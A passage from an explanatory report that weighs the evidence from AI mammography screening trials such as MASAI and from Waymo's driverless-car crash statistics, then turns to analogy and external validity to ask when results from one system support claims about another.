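The press release also reports 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, based on 43 cases against 59. The same formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio, so this difference could also be chance, and Gommers and colleagues present it only as a description of the data. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the 12% "nonsignificant". Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* claimed that AI had now been shown to improve outcomes for patients with breast cancer, but MASAI did not measure deaths, and the outcome it did measure did not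 demonstrably improve. Jessie Gommers was more careful, saying in remarks published by AJMC (2026) that the results "potentially justify using AI to ease the substantial pressure on radiologists' workloads".

### Where the extra cancers came from

One improvement in the final results was statistically significant. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the gain in sensitivity reflects the 29% rise in detection, so it is not better evidence of benefit than the interval cancer results.

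The researchers counted interval cancers as cancers that screening had missed, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer to begin with. Yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, because screening found 76 more and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

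Chance may account for some of the 65. Many of the rest were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later, and for those women an earlier diagnosis could mean gentler treatment. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble and the woman is treated unnecessarily. One round of screening is not enough to tell how many cases each explanation accounts for. If the software mainly brings diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds.

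The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, and each group had three. Less reassuringly, 33 of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and the two groups had similar numbers of tumours over 20 millimetres, at 44 and 48.

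Tomosynthesis, an earlier breast screening technology that builds a layered image from several X-rays, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography. But Lång and colleagues point out that studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI software, and people who cite it as a success for "AI" leave out the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every exam, and the software could not recall anyone. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists who took part had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms.

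The radiologists' contribution is clearest in the exams with the extra flag. In results from the first 80,000 women, the software gave 490 exams this flag. The radiologists recalled only 189 of those women, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The flags were very useful, since just over 1% of the exams the software read contained more than half of the cancers that screening found. But if the radiologists had recalled everyone with a flag, they would have called back another 301 women, most of them probably healthy, in a group that already had 617 false alarms. Hernström and colleagues conclude that the final decision should stay with the radiologist.

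The setting was also narrow. All the readings took place at one centre in Malmö, on images from one manufacturer's machines, with version 1.7 of Transpara. Swedish radiologists also recall few women. In MASAI they recalled about 2%, roughly half the rate in the German study described next. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well for different ethnic groups. They note that up to 35% of the local target population has an immigrant background.

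### Other screening studies

PRAIM, a German study, is several times larger than MASAI but has a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose for each exam whether to open the images in a viewer with AI support. The software, Vara MG, labelled clearly unsuspicious exams as normal. It also had what its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist was about to clear an exam it had rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and pointed to the suspicious area.

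Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls did not rise. These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, the two groups contained different kinds of exams, and the software rated 59% as normal in one group and 53% in the other. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the exams to account for who had read them and how the software had rated them. Before this adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The adjusted result held up in several checks of the method. It is good evidence, but random assignment would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

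The safety net's alerts help explain the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in exams the software had labelled normal. More than half of the additional cancers in the adjusted figures were in situ, and the rise in invasive cancers alone (5.2 against 4.8 per 1,000) could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis could therefore account for more of the gain in PRAIM than in MASAI.

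AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, went further than either study by leaving some exams to the software alone. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, the researchers assessed the exams of 31,301 women both with standard double reading and with a strategy in which no radiologist read the exams that the software, Transpara, rated low-risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the exams under this strategy. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure.

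The Spanish results also differed by type of image. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis. A result from one kind of X-ray therefore did not carry over to another, even with the same software in the same city.

A smaller British study, GEMINI, shows that results depend heavily on how a clinic uses the software. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran a different product, Mia, alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Other readers reviewed 1,345 exams for which Mia had recommended a recall and the radiologists had not. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. The researchers also modelled 17 ways of using the software. Some saved a great deal of reading but raised recalls, while others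 improved every measure. Most of the savings are simulated, on the assumption that radiologists would read the same way if the software replaced a colleague.

| Study | Design | Women | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Recalls with AI | Radiologists' workload with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | 105,915 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 8% more, within the range of chance | 44% lower |
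| PRAIM, Germany | Observational, adjusted | 461,818 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 2.5% fewer, within the range of chance | Not compared |
| AITIC, Spain | Every exam assessed both ways | 31,301 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 15% more | 64% lower |
| GEMINI, Scotland | Partly simulated | 10,889 | 10.7 and 9.7 | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% lower |

Detection rates cannot be compared between rows because the programmes invite women of different ages and at different intervals. Within each row, radiologists found more cancers with the help of AI, and it is encouraging that this held for three different products. All three were built specifically for mammograms and are not general-purpose models.

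Pooled results are less impressive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found that detection with AI was almost identical to detection with double reading (ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07). Recall rates were also similar. These results do not contradict MASAI, because the pool includes retrospective studies and several ways of using the software, but they suggest that MASAI's 29% increase is at the high end of what other programmes should expect.

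Researchers have also begun to use AI to predict which women need more than a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammograms were clear but whom the software rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure". This result can't be added to MASAI's figures as more evidence of the same thing, because the MRI scans found the cancers and the software only selected whom to scan.

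A much larger British trial, EDITH, will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

### An earlier false precedent

Breast screening has already used an older generation of software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD product in 1998. American clinics adopted it widely, but later evidence from everyday practice was disappointing.

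In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of clinics that introduced CAD. As Lång and colleagues summarise it, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other research found more false alarms and higher costs with CAD. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without CAD and found that it had not made radiologists more accurate. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening "could ultimately not be justified".

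CAD's record was a poor guide to Transpara's results in MASAI, even though the two do nearly the same job on the same kind of image and are much closer to each other than either is to a chatbot. Transpara learned from far more images than CAD did, and in the Swedish trial it raised detection of invasive cancers by 24% with almost no additional false alarms. CAD's history is still a useful reason to count invasive and in situ cancers separately. CAD typically increased detection of in situ cancers but not invasive ones, and PRAIM's adjusted figures resemble that pattern more than MASAI's do.

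### When the software or the X-ray machine changes

MASAI's results are for version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 past exams from Norway.

The new version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women who had had false alarms, up from 25.2%. It did no better on the 200 interval cancers, the kind that MASAI's main outcome counted, giving 89 of them a 10 compared with the old version's 90. Between versions, 23 of these cancers moved up to a 10 and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists read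 an exam scored 10 but only one reads an exam scored 9, so an update can change how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram even when the totals barely change.

The X-ray machine can also affect how many women the AI flags. Software of this kind recommends a recall when its score passes a fixed threshold, so it will flag more women if a new machine or new image-processing software makes every image look slightly more suspicious. An earlier study at the Aberdeen hospital had indicated that such changes could affect the AI, so de Vries and colleagues had all updates to the mammography machines paused during GEMINI. Mia still flagged 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that a machine update just before GEMINI began may have been responsible, though the difference could also have been natural variation. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating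 Mia before GEMINI, but there was no time.

Google's mammography system had the same problem in the National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two phases of testing. On 115,973 archived mammograms, the system found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly lower specificity. (Both percentages are lower than MASAI's because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.) The researchers then ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the archived ones that they had to reset its threshold.

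*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the past decade's research, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 across studies. AUC is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random exam with cancer than to a random exam without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect software 1. For a new programme, the reviewers would expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and they advise each programme to test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

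### What AI does to the people who use it

The MASAI researchers expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial to use this influence. A radiologist who knows that an exam scored 2 should be less inclined to recall the woman over a doubtful shadow, and one who sees a 10 should look more closely. The low number of false alarms suggests that this worked.

The same influence does harm when the software is wrong. In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately incorrect. The incorrect suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, but they also misled very experienced ones. Psychologists call this automation bias. Because MASAI's radiologists were mostly experienced, a clinic with junior staff might not get the same results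 with the same software. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time.

Doctors may also lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields where the benefits of AI are best supported. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. When those doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths less often than they had before it was introduced. The study was observational, so another change at the clinics in the same period could explain the drop.

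MASAI shows no sign of a similar decline. Detection in the control group stayed at about 5 per 1,000, the programme's rate before the trial. But the trial lasted only 20 months, and because of the randomisation, each radiologist still did about half of their reading sessions without the software. Radiologists at a clinic that uses the software for every exam would not get that practice.

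## What do crash figures show about driverless cars?

Driverless cars have no equivalent of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned participants to screening with or without AI. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, and the operator chooses which streets it uses. Researchers therefore compare the taxis' crashes per mile with an estimate of the crash rate for human drivers in the same places. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo.

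By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In its latest release, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury (covered in Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, September 2026). The previous release, which covered 220.6 million miles through March, gave 94% and 82%. Both releases count crashes regardless of fault.

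Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against a human benchmark of 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo car is probably the one in front.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It then weights the rate towards the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

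For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human figure would be about 696 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its airbag figure is also 82% lower than the human one.

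A less obvious choice is whether to count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the human figure of 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

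The benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk and exhausted ones. That makes it the right comparison for estimating what happens if Waymo replaces typical driving, but it can't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way. They have done better at separating the effect of newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

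Waymo's methods have been through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied them to the first 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes the mileage and the list of crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

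### Three serious crashes

The 95% figure rests on very few events, and anyone can recover the number from the published results. Waymo reports a reduction of 94.8%, or 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. If *E* is the number expected of human drivers, then

*E* = 55 / 0.948 ≈ 58,

and Waymo's own count is 58 − 55 = 3.

A count of three could easily have been one or six by luck. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer when the true average is 8.8, and the same chance of seeing three or more when it is 0.6. Dividing these averages by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 15% of that rate. This corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%, which is a strong result for so small a count.

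The number of serious crashes hasn't changed for some time. The release that ran through December 2025 gave a reduction of 92%, or 35 fewer crashes, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 38. The March release implies 3 where human drivers would have had 50. The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because the fleet drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 more over that distance.

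Either the half-year was excellent or the low count of serious crashes is partly due to late reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that grades the injury, and marks it "unknown" until then. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Yet the Phoenix figures imply one serious crash in total, the same as in March, so the Scottsdale crash is probably not in the count yet. If late reports doubled the total across all cities from three to six, the reduction would still be about 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

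### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) headline result cited earlier, 68% fewer crashes, comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers built their own benchmark from state crash data instead of using Waymo's. They are independent of Waymo, although Teoh and Kidd have co-written guidelines for this kind of study with Waymo researchers.

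The researchers' main difficulty was removing the minor bumps that only companies report. They began with 1,692 reports that operators of automated cars had filed with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 241 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, lacked a usable description, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

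The three researchers read the other 736 accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. At least two of them had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Waymo cars were in 89 of these, and in 64 of those, nobody was at the wheel.

The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if the researchers had counted all 372, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 they were sure about. They chose the more cautious of the two filtered figures by including every "maybe". Police involvement provided a check on their judgements, as police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged too minor.

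On this count, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of about 68%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

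| City | IIHS: driverless miles, 2021–2024 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes against human rate | Waymo: driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo: injury crashes against human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 76% lower | 92.1 million | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 35% lower | 82.4 million | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 71% lower | 67.1 million | 65% lower |
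| Austin | 0.6 million | 3% higher | 21.1 million | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Not studied | Not studied | 8.6 million | 87% lower |
| All | 50.0 million | 68% lower | 271.3 million | 82% lower |

The 4% higher rate that the IIHS summary gives for Austin is based on two crashes, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The interval runs from 87% lower to almost four times as high, so the result is practically uninformative about Austin. Waymo's later data from the city cover almost 40 times the mileage and are much more informative.

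San Francisco looks like the weakest of the larger cities in one study and the best in the other. This is partly because one column counts all reportable crashes and the other counts only those with injuries, but mostly because the human benchmarks differ. The IIHS benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's is 6.71 because it covers the places where the company's taxis drive, gives extra weight to the busiest districts and adjusts for unreported crashes.

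Waymo's benchmark probably better matches the streets its cars use. But the human crash rate for "San Francisco" can differ fivefold depending on where a researcher draws the boundary, and readers can't see this when a percentage is quoted without its benchmark. Even against the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% lower.

Empty cars also account for some of the reduction in injuries, because they have nobody inside to hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which it carried passengers. Empty cars can't account for the similar reduction in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

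IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo had voluntarily published enough mileage data. The crashes it had on record for other companies included 50 reportable ones for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Teoh and colleagues say that their results may not hold for other operators, or even for cities that Waymo enters later.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

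Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far would be enough. Americans were then dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless fleet had exactly that death rate. The chance that it would cover *n* miles without a single death is

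e^(−*rn*), where *r* = 1.09 / 100,000,000.

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than people, this chance has to fall to 5%. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years to cover RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At the end of June its total was less than 4 million miles short of RAND's figure, and at its spring pace it would have covered the rest within about a week.

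But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, according to SegmentFault, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped for a red light in San Francisco, and the six-car pile-up killed one person. The second crash was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account, in which its car had slowed to 8 miles an hour to turn right and was giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Boing Boing (2025), citing local news and a Waymo spokesperson, reports that another vehicle then struck the rider and drove off.

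Waymo's driving does not seem to have caused either death, but both should be counted because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. With two deaths instead of none, the same method requires about 578 million miles, a little over twice the distance Waymo had driven.

RAND's human rate is also an imperfect match for Waymo's total, because it counts people killed on all kinds of American road, while Waymo's total counts its vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the four cities, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each driver separately. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's total of two is a third of that, but the 95% interval for its rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above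 it.

By this measure Waymo was very close to the threshold. With no more fatal crashes, it would need about 286 million miles, a total it would have reached before the end of July 2026. A third fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 352 million. The comparison probably favors Waymo somewhat, because the human data include fast suburban roads, where crashes are more often deadly. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers.

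Waymo has also produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing each driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulated traffic is simpler than real traffic, and Waymo ran the test itself, but the result fits what is known about the two real deaths. A carefully driven car can avoid causing a fatal crash much more easily than it can avoid being hit by another car.

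### "We don't know" and "we absolutely do"

David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, and Kelsey Piper, who defended Waymo in The Argument, disagree about whether this record shows that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Zipper says "we don't know", while Piper says "we absolutely do".

The best evidence for Zipper's answer is the data on deaths. Road safety campaigns aim above all to prevent deaths, and the data do not yet establish that Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. The argument against delaying driverless cars also depends on deaths. Zipper's answer is even easier to defend for driverless cars in general, since no company other than Waymo has a usable crash rate.

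Piper can point to large, statistically significant falls in injury crashes, serious injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims. Researchers outside the company have confirmed the general pattern using a different method. A badly chosen benchmark might explain a finding of 10% fewer crashes, but it is very hard to think of a benchmark error that would make an ordinary driver appear to have 95% fewer serious crashes.

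The dispute is partly about whether fewer serious injuries imply fewer deaths. They usually would, because speeding, drink and distraction cause many of the worst crashes, and Waymo's software is designed to obey the speed limit and can't drink or look at a phone. But the two figures need not fall equally. The city percentages imply that two of Waymo's three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, so the two deaths may well be among the three. For human drivers, the comparable proportion is closer to one in ten. With such small numbers, the difference may be chance, or the severe crashes that remain may mainly be those in which someone else was driving very dangerously.

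Outside reviews of individual crashes support the second explanation. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found the pattern its title describes. In an earlier set of 38 crashes, according to SegmentFault, Waymo was clearly at fault in only one, and other parties were mostly or entirely to blame in 34. These reviews rely largely on descriptions that Waymo wrote, though inventing an account would be risky because its cars record so much video.

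Piper is right that Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers, and the evidence is as good as anyone could reasonably expect for such a new technology. Zipper is right that nobody has shown the same for deaths, though the best estimate is that Waymo's death rate is also lower. Neither conclusion holds for driverless cars in general.

### What the crash rate leaves out

Dangerous driving does not affect the crash rate until it causes a crash. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal across the United States. The school district in Austin recorded at least 19 cases. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which meant updating the cars' software. None of the Austin cases injured a child, so they do not affect the 82% figure.

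Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, millions of times a year in the United States, and correcting one driver does not correct the others. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car makes a mistake with a school bus, the rest of the fleet is likely to make it too, but a successful update corrects every car at once.

A single crash can be hard to judge even with a full recording, as a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows. A nine-year-old ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

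If Waymo's model is right, the software probably spared the child a worse injury. But the comparison starts when the child comes into view, so it doesn't address whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 miles an hour past double-parked cars outside a school. Waymo's statistics count the collision as one more pedestrian injury, and the total of 7 is still far below the 93 expected of human drivers.

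The figures leave out some problems by definition. The benchmark covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway driving that Waymo suspended in June 2026. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall that same month. The mileage also excludes trips with a test driver aboard. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions test drivers hurt by sudden braking. It also mentions taxis that got in the way of emergency services, which could lead to a death without any crash.

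The data also lack driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much of it. The 271 million miles combine every version of the cars and their software since the service began, including recent ones with generative components. Waymo replies, reasonably, that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The average is therefore good evidence about the programme as a whole but weaker evidence about the latest update.

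### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. Like Waymo, it published encouraging figures, reporting in September 2023 that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

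California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took all its driverless cars off the road. The federal regulator later penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first reports of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

Cruise's 65% figure may have been accurate, but it came mostly from minor collisions over a few million miles, so it could not have shown what the car would do with a person trapped beneath it. Waymo's record is far longer and includes many more severe situations, so a failure of that kind is less likely to have gone undetected. Cruise also withheld the most important fact about its worst crash, which could happen with any operator because regulators and researchers learn about most crashes from the company involved.

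The IIHS data do not show whether Cruise's cars were worse drivers than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was or might have been the main cause in 9 of its 41 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. These numbers are too small for the difference to mean much, and without Cruise's mileage nobody can calculate its crash rate.

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, too late for the IIHS study. At first, an employee who could stop the car rode in the passenger seat, so a crash rate for those trips would not be comparable with Waymo's driverless rate. Tesla also had the descriptions in its early crash reports withheld from the public as confidential business information. The IIHS researchers used such descriptions to decide which crashes to count, so they could not have applied their method to those reports even if they had known the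 mileage.

Waymo's results can't show how safe Tesla's taxis are. The two companies' taxis operate on some of the same streets, but Tesla's rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. Tesla also wrote its own software, chose its own operating area and decided for itself when its cars were ready to drive alone.

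## When does evidence about one system support a claim about another?

Waymo's record is weak evidence about Tesla's taxis, although both companies carry passengers around Austin. The Swedish screening trial MASAI provided good evidence about whether German clinics would find more cancers with the same software, but poor evidence about how many women they would recall. Philosophers, statisticians, computer scientists and safety engineers have used different methods to study when a result from one case applies to another, but their answers overlap enough to make a short list of conditions.

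### Which similarities matter

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from analogy. It holds that if two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further property, the other probably has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid used one to argue that other planets might have life, since they orbit the sun and rotate as the Earth does, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill later wrote that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. On that view, one could judge an analogy by counting similarities and differences.

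Counting the similarities between two systems does not show whether evidence about one supports a claim about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows this by comparing swans of the same colour with lines of the same length. In both cases, everything matches itself, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. The count also depends on who is counting, because an advocate of the analogy will list more similarities and a critic more differences.

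Some similarities weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Because cold makes life harder, the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, than for life there today. This is true even though Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was then.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements. The shared features must be causally connected, in the source, to the property being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows more kinds of connection. In his version, one explains how the shared features led to the result in the source, then checks whether anything known about the target would break that link. Whether a difference matters then depends on the conclusion. A taxi's colour doesn't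 affect how well it brakes, but it may affect how soon other drivers notice it.

Judges reason this way about precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a drinks manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. British courts extended the ruling to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to a defective crane that injured a workman. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the ruling depended on the drinker having no chance to inspect the drink, whereas the workman could examine the crane and knew about its defects.

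Cancer screening systems and driverless cars are like generative AI in that they are AI and learn from data, but either similarity supports a claim that generative AI is safe only if it is what made those systems safe.

### Carrying a number from one city to another

It is easy to warn that a result might not hold elsewhere, and much harder to state what would have to be true for it to hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They try to put the assumptions in public too. In their main example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles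 and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for a probability in Los Angeles, the source city, and P* for one in New York, the target city. The outcome is y, the treatment is x, and z is an age group. "do(x)" means that researchers assign the treatment rather than observe people who chose it. So P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome among people in age group z who are assigned the treatment in Los Angeles, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. The formula multiplies these two numbers for each age group and adds up the products (Σ_z), which gives the chance of the outcome if New Yorkers were assigned the treatment, without a second trial there.

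Crash rates can be carried over in the same way. Let x be driving by a taxi company's software, y a crash and z a type of road. The figures below are invented.

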